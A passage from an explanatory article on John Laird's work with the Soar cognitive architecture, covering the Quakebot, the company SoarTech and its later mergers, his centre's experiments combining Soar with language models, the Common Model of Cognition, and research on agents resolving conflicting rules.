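A prediction could take the Quakebot a few seconds, long enough to spoil an ambush, but with chunking it had to work each one out only once. Under one learned rule, if an enemy with full health and a basic weapon was in room 11, and the Quakebot was two rooms from room 3, the enemy would go to room 3 through door 7. Such a rule is useless in any other building. Laird considered this appropriate, because the prediction holds only in those circumstances, and he suggested training Quakebots in advance so they would start with many predictions. Chunking made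 Soar faster at repeating particular answers, but people had written the tactics and the method of prediction.

The weakest assumption is that the enemy thinks like the Quakebot. Laird's group extended the Quakebot to record which weapons each opponent preferred, but it could not learn a new tactic from being surprised. A person ambushed once outside a dead-end room would presumably expect an ambush there the next time. The designer also had to decide in advance when a prediction was worth making. Laird described the ambushes in detail but did not report how many more games the Quakebot won with them. He called the science "a bit of a rehash" of earlier research on modelling opponents and planning, but argued that the work was valuable because it made these methods work together in a fast, competitive setting.

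He also noticed that researchers and game companies want different things. Recording weapon preferences was too limited to satisfy him as a researcher, but he thought it might be all a commercial game needed. This is a difficulty for the argument that games are a good testbed for human-level intelligence, because game companies can stop once a character is fun to play against.

The work returned to military training in 2004 with MOUTBOT, in which Soar controlled individual adversaries who defended a building against trainees. In 2011 Laird's group built a player for Liar's Dice, a bluffing game with hidden dice. The player used simple models of its opponents and improved through reinforcement learning. For years the public could play against an iPhone version, which did not learn. By 2022 James Boggs was starting on a single agent for many Atari games. The plan was to give it general knowledge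 of two-dimensional games and simple instructions, in the hope that it would learn far faster than neural networks trained by trial and error alone.

### The company

Soar Technology went into business to move TacAir-Soar and RWA-Soar from the universities into the armed forces, according to Nielsen and colleagues. Its first transfer was to the Air Force laboratory in Mesa. A company made sense because a university research group is poorly placed to maintain software for a military customer over many years.

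Sources disagree about when Soar Technology was founded. The company gives 1998. Inknowvation's *Soar Technology Inc*, a profile based on government small-business grants, gives 1997 for the founding and 1998 for the first grant. University of Michigan Innovation Partnerships' *Soar Technology* page gives 2003, which can't be right because the company was flying simulated F-16s in 1998. The 1997 and 1998 dates are easy to reconcile if the founders set up the company around the turn of the year.

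Laird was one of several founders of Soar Technology, now called SoarTech. The podcast page *AI Agents to Model Human Cognition with John Laird* (2026) calls him "a founder", but it is less clear who the others were. The most likely are Jones and Nielsen, who had both worked on TacAir-Soar. Jones became the company's chief scientist and a vice president, while Laird remained a professor at Michigan until he retired. Laird is not among the seven executives on the company's leadership page.

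Concentrate's local business report *Soar Technology’s real smarts creates artificial intelligence, and jobs* says the company grew from five employees to 35 in about a decade. Most of its work was contract research for the Department of Defense. It received 146 awards from the federal small-business research programme, by Inknowvation's count. The company also started a spin-off, Soar Automotive, to adapt its technology to self-driving cars, according to Concentrate's *Ann Arbor defense contractor develops autonomous-vehicle spinoff at SPARK Ypsi*.

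In May 2024 SoarTech (2024) announced that it had become a wholly owned subsidiary of Accelint, a group of five defence-technology businesses. The private equity firm Trive Capital had controlled Accelint since November 2022, according to the stock-listing research firm Renaissance Capital (2026). Trive later combined Accelint with Vitesse, another of its groups, to form Lyntris. Barchart's *Dear Future Lyntris Stock Investors, Mark Your Calendars for August 19* (2026) dates the merger to May 2026.

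Lyntris listed on the New York Stock Exchange that August, with 17 million shares sold at $17.50 each. The planned range was $19 to $22, as Renaissance Capital's *Defense tech roll-up Lyntris prices downsized IPO at $17.50, below the range* (2026) reports. Existing stockholders sold about two thirds of the shares, and Lyntris received none of the money from those, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), the underwriters' law firm. The group had revenue of $451 million in the year to June 2026, so Laird's old company is now a small part of a much larger defence business.

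Soar is free software that Laird's group developed at the university, and its ownership did not pass to SoarTech, although the company's website refers to "our Soar Cognitive Architecture". The University of Michigan's *Commercial Organizations Using Soar* lists two companies that use it, SoarTech and Cogniteam, an Israeli robotics firm. SoarTech's current business covers military training, autonomous systems and medical readiness, and much of it need not involve Soar. In 2023 its staff won a best-paper award for comparing methods of "behaviour cloning", in which a program learns to imitate recorded examples, as a way to build simulated adversaries. TacAir-Soar's developers had built theirs by interviewing experts and writing down the rules.

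## The Center for Integrated Cognition and work with language models

Laird now works at the Center for Integrated Cognition, a small research group in Ann Arbor within the IQM Research Institute. He is the centre's co-director and principal cognitive architect, according to the podcast AI and You. The centre was publishing by August 2022, about three months after he retired from the university. That month, Kirk, Wray and colleagues (2022) posted *Integrating Diverse Knowledge Sources for Online One-shot Learning of Novel Tasks*, a paper on a Soar agent for a simulated office robot.

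Laird's colleagues at the center are Robert Wray, James Kirk, Steven Jones and Peter Lindes. Kirk, Jones and Lindes earned their doctorates in his group at Michigan. Kirk had taught Rosie its games, Jones had programmed the part of Soar's memory that favours facts linked to the current situation, and Lindes had built a model of how people understand sentences. The Office of Naval Research has funded much of the group's recent work.

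People have always had to supply a Soar agent's knowledge, as when they wrote it down for TacAir-Soar or taught it to Rosie. The centre aims to get some of it from a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language.

### Getting a goal from a language model

A person who teaches Rosie a task states the goal. The centre had a similar agent ask an LLM for the goal instead. The difficulty is getting an answer that suits the particular robot and the room it is in. *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis* (Kirk, Wray and colleagues, 2024) lists four requirements: the agent must understand the answer's wording, see the objects mentioned and be physically able to do what the answer implies, and the result must be what the user wants.

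Their method, STARS, works like this for a mug in a dish rack:

1. The agent fills in a template with the task, the object and its location, adds some sample answers in language it can read, and sends this to the LLM. It collects several of the most probable answers.
2. It runs each answer through its own language processing and simulates acting on it. This reveals unknown words, objects it can't see and things it can't pick up.
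3. It sends a faulty answer back with the reason, for example that it can't see a cabinet. The LLM produces new answers, and the agent checks those too.
4. It gives the LLM a numbered list of the answers that passed and asks which is the most reasonable goal.
5. If a person is supervising, the agent asks for a yes or no. After a no, it offers another answer from the list. The person has to state the goal only if every answer is wrong.
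6. The agent plans how to reach the goal and carries out the plan. Chunking turns the planning into rules, so the next mug in the rack requires no LLM, planning or supervision.

The agent asks for a goal rather than a list of steps because the same goal can require different steps on another day. If the cupboard is already open, for instance, the robot doesn't need to open it.

### The 2024 experiment

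Kirk and colleagues tested STARS on a simulated one-armed robot. It had to tidy a kitchen containing 35 objects, put away 15 groceries and clear 12 objects from an office desk. GPT-3 produced and repaired the answers, and GPT-4 chose among them. A person named each job and its main parts, such as unloading the dish rack. The score was the share of goals the robot achieved. The goals covered where objects ended up and whether the doors were closed.

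The baseline was the group's earlier method, which used the same kind of template but took GPT-3's most probable answer without checking it. Both methods completed every job with a supervisor, so the last two columns compare how many words the supervisor had to supply.

| Job | Completed alone, earlier method | Completed alone, STARS | Supervisor's words, earlier method | Supervisor's words, STARS |
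|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 52.5% | 77.5% | 403 | 127 |
| Groceries | 66.7% | 94.4% | 92 | 44 |
| Office | 35.7% | 92.9% | 184 | 60 |

Collecting more answers did not help by itself, and in the office it lowered the score to 21.4 percent. Checking and repairing the answers raised the score to 64.3 percent, and letting GPT-4 choose among them raised it to 92.9 percent. The checks mattered because the robot could not have used 85 percent of the answers it received for the office, and only 5 percent met all four requirements.

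The kitchen score was lower largely because the agent couldn't tell a clean mug from a dirty one. The experimenters had decided that dishes on the table were dirty, but the agent had no way to know this. When they gave GPT-4 this fact and a few similar ones, the score rose to 92.5 percent. Even without these facts, every goal the robot used in the kitchen was one that some household might want. The remaining errors were about what this particular user wanted, which even a better LLM would have to ask about.

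When asked to do each job a second time, the robot completed everything without consulting the LLM, and the person said only two words, such as "tidy kitchen". This resembles the 7 decisions in the old R1-Soar table. The agent had kept what it learned, but repeating the same job is a weak test of whether the learning carries over to a different kitchen.

Most of the figures come from a single run, although ten runs of STARS on each job varied little. Kirk and colleagues did not compare STARS directly with rival systems such as SayCan, which learn sequences of actions rather than goals. In the kitchen, STARS used more than three times as much LLM text as the earlier method. GPT-3 is several generations old, so the proportion of unusable answers is a poor guide to current models.

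Wray, Kirk and Laird next gave the LLM a larger role. In *Eliciting Problem Specifications via Large Language Models* (2024), it translated a plain-English description of a class of problems into a semi-formal specification that an existing reasoning program could use. People had always done this translation for Soar, and the eight-puzzle results of the 1980s had shown how much depended on doing it well. A journal version followed in 2025.

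In 2025, the same three researchers also published *Applying Cognitive Design Patterns to General LLM Agents*, which identifies designs that recur in older AI architectures and looks for them in agents built around LLMs. They used the missing designs to predict what researchers would need to work on next.

### A transformer inside Soar

In STARS, the LLM stays outside Soar and does not learn from the robot's experience. Laird, Wray and colleagues had already suggested a closer combination in *Proposal for Cognitive Architecture and Transformer Integration* (2023). They proposed giving Soar a small transformer, the type of neural network behind most LLMs, as an additional long-term memory and training it while the agent works.

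Just as an LLM learns to predict the next word, this transformer would learn to predict the next change in working memory, whether a perception, a thought or an action. It would train on each change as it happened. Its predictions would go into a separate area of working memory, so the agent could use them without mistaking them for what it had seen. The agent could request a prediction, or the transformer could generate one unprompted.

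Soar's episodic memory stores particular events, so an agent can use it to recall exactly what it promised someone. The transformer would generalise over many such events and could predict what kind of promise the agent would make in a new situation. Laird and colleagues hoped this would help agents notice unusual events, anticipate what would happen and prepare for it.

They acknowledged obstacles. Transformers normally read a line of tokens (pieces of text such as parts of words), whereas Soar's working memory is a network of linked symbols in which many things change at once. Developers also train transformers in bulk, going over the same data repeatedly, but an agent has each experience only once. Learning from new experiences might erase what it learned from old ones, and one agent's experience might be too little to train a transformer.

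As a fallback, they proposed a process resembling sleep, in which a robot might work for eight hours with a fixed transformer, then retrain it by replaying the day from episodic memory. This looks more practical because it uses existing training methods. They reported no working version of either design in the proposal, and none appears in the later titles on Michigan's publication list.

### The Common Model of Cognition

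Laird has also tried to establish what Soar has in common with other cognitive architectures. In 2017 he, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom published a "standard model of the mind", now called the Common Model of Cognition. Lebiere, a psychology researcher at Carnegie Mellon, has worked on ACT-R since 1991, according to Interalia Magazine's *Cross-pollination among neuroscience, psychology and AI research yields a foundational understanding*. Rosenbloom had worked on Soar before developing another architecture, Sigma. Andrea Stocco, a psychologist at the University of Washington, joined them in later work.

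*A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (Laird, Lebiere and colleagues, 2025) summarises the model. Working memory, at the centre, holds the current situation and goals. Around it are perception, movement and two long-term memories: procedural memory for knowing what to do, and declarative memory for facts. In each cycle, procedural memory selects one action based on the contents of working memory. The action may change working memory directly, start a movement or request a fact, which then appears in working memory for a later cycle.

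The memories hold symbols with numbers attached that record, for example, how recently the agent used a fact or how useful an action has been. The agent learns automatically by compiling its reasoning into new procedures, adjusting its choices based on reward and storing new facts. The model does not specify how the memories or learning work internally, which makes it easier for builders of different architectures to agree on it but harder to prove it wrong.

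Stocco, Laird and five others, including Lebiere and Rosenbloom, compared the model with connectome data, which are brain-imaging data on how regions of the brain are linked, in a 2021 paper in *NeuroImage*. They concluded that the data supported the model across several domains of thought. Such a test can show whether activity in those regions fits the connections the model predicts, but not that the brain stores if-then rules or that a program with the same connections would think like a person. Four of the seven researchers had also helped develop the model, so an independent test would carry more weight.

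The original model covers routine thinking. In 2024 Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues, in *A Proposal for Extending the Common Model of Cognition to Emotion*, suggested adding modules for emotion and for the agent's assessment of its own state. The 2025 proposal deals with metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. Some architectures put a separate supervisor above the ordinary machinery. Laird and colleagues instead want the same machinery to do both jobs, with three additions:

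- reports in working memory on how each module is doing, such as whether a memory search failed
- an episodic memory, so the agent can go back over its earlier reasoning
- a way to represent imagined situations without confusing them with the real one.

One of their examples is a robot that puts leftovers in a refrigerator and closes the door after every item. Its instructor tells it to do better. The robot recalls the episode, notices that it keeps closing the door just before opening it again, and imagines standing at the refrigerator with more items to store. It then learns to leave the door open until it has finished.

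Soar could already do much of this with its substates and episodic memory. ACT-R has no equivalent of substates and can do only part of what episodic memory does. The extension would therefore bring the Common Model closer to Soar, particularly to the universal subgoaling of Laird's thesis. The proposal includes worked examples but no experiment. A fuller account by the same four researchers, *Unified, Comprehensive Metacognition within the Common Model of Cognition*, is in press for the 2026 conference on artificial general intelligence.

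### When an agent cannot obey every rule

Metacognition is also part of the centre's approach to building agents that can follow laws, orders and customs when they work among people. Wray, Jones and Laird call these constraints "messy" in *Computational-level Analysis of Constraint Compliance for General Intelligence* (2023) because they are often vague and may conflict. The three returned to the problem in *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints* (2026), which appeared in a special track on AI alignment at AAAI's conference. They hold that training can't prepare an agent for every conflict, so they ask what it would need to know to resolve an unfamiliar one as people would expect.

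Their examples involve a simulated autonomous ship. In one, the ship is urgently returning to base when it learns, 20 nautical miles from port, that a sailor fell overboard further back. It has enough fuel to go back about 10 miles. Weighing the value of a rescue against the value of getting home produced reasonable totals over 1,000 simulated cases, but sometimes the ship spotted the sailor and then turned away. Most people think seeing someone in the water creates a duty to rescue them. A policy of never leaving a sailor once spotted did almost as well overall. The agent therefore needs preferences that can change when it sees the sailor.

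In another example, pirates attack four merchant ships at once and the autonomous ship can help only one. Ranking its orders doesn't help, because all four cases fall under the same order. Jones and colleagues compared three strategies: going to the nearest ship, going to the one with the highest ransom, and multiplying each ship's ransom by the chance of preventing its capture. The third did best. Under that strategy, a 10 percent chance of preventing a $4 million ransom, for instance, would count for $400,000, less than the $800,000 for an 80 percent chance of preventing a $1 million ransom.

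Command then sends a memo reporting that more merchant ships now have water cannons to repel pirates. An agent that ignores the memo may rush to help a ship that can defend itself. But the agent has to judge its sources as well as its options, because the same news would deserve less trust in an anonymous social-media post.

Jones and colleagues identified seven kinds of knowledge that such an agent needs. They found that none of ten earlier approaches supplied all seven, and no agent yet has them all. They suggest that an agent facing a new conflict should first use metacognition to work out what kind of problem it has. They did not ask people what they would want the ship to do. They also designed the scenarios to expose particular gaps in knowledge, so the simulations illustrate the requirements more than they test them.

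### Laird on language models, and a reply

Laird has discussed these subjects on two podcasts. On AI and You in October 2024, he talked about symbols and neural networks, how LLMs reason and how people might recognise artificial general intelligence. In May 2026 he joined the computer scientist Tom Mitchell on Machine Learning: How Did We Get Here?, in an episode that presented his career as a forty-year attempt to build an agent with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In Interalia Magazine he describes his subject as "how to combine the core mechanisms necessary to yield general human-like intelligence".

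Laird has criticized LLMs in writing for supplying only part of this combination. *Thinking About Thinking* (2022), an article he co-wrote for Social Science Space, described the AI systems of the time as trained for single tasks and warned that fluent text could give a "false impression of a mind at work". In the transformer proposal a year later, he and his colleagues praised LLMs for retrieving relevant knowledge but said they lacked perception, decision-making, planning and several kinds of reasoning. They also said LLMs could not retain what they learned while in use. An LLM can adapt to its prompt, but they wrote that "it seems odd to call it learning", because nothing in the model changes. They did not want the agent to think only in words, though they left open whether language might turn out to be enough.

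Some of this is now out of date. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) describes LLM agents that work on a task over many steps, use tools, observe the results and change course. They include coding agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and general-purpose agents. It is hard to argue that such agents do only one narrow task or cannot make decisions.

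The complaint about learning has held up better, but it too has a good answer. An agent can save lessons from its work and retrieve them later without any change to the underlying LLM. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) describes how to draw such lessons from successes, failures, recoveries and needlessly slow solutions. Laird and colleagues had accepted in 2023 that adding a memory to an LLM could produce persistent learning. The remaining, narrower disagreement is over whether storing notes outside a fixed model is enough or the model itself has to learn from experience. The survey reports that what one agent learns often stays tied to that agent and its task, so another may have to rediscover it. Soar has had a similar problem, for example with the Quakebot's rules about particular rooms.

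Some of the structure around today's LLMs also resembles Soar, and at least some researchers borrowed it deliberately. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) cites Laird's work and compares an LLM to a set of production rules. A rule proposes a way to change a piece of text, while an LLM assigns probabilities to many possible changes. The paper therefore suggests that the controls built for rules could also organise LLMs. Its framework describes an agent by its working and long-term memories, its internal and external actions, and its procedure for making decisions.

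Cognitive science is still a source of designs for LLM agents. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) recommends using models of human thought to decide which steps an agent should take and in what order. This is good evidence that Laird's field has influenced how researchers think about LLM agents, but much weaker evidence that it has influenced commercial products, whose developers may have arrived at memories and decision loops by trial and error. The borrowed designs also reverse the centre's arrangement in STARS, where Soar makes the decisions and consults an LLM. In the framework of Sumers and colleagues, the LLM takes the place of the rules.
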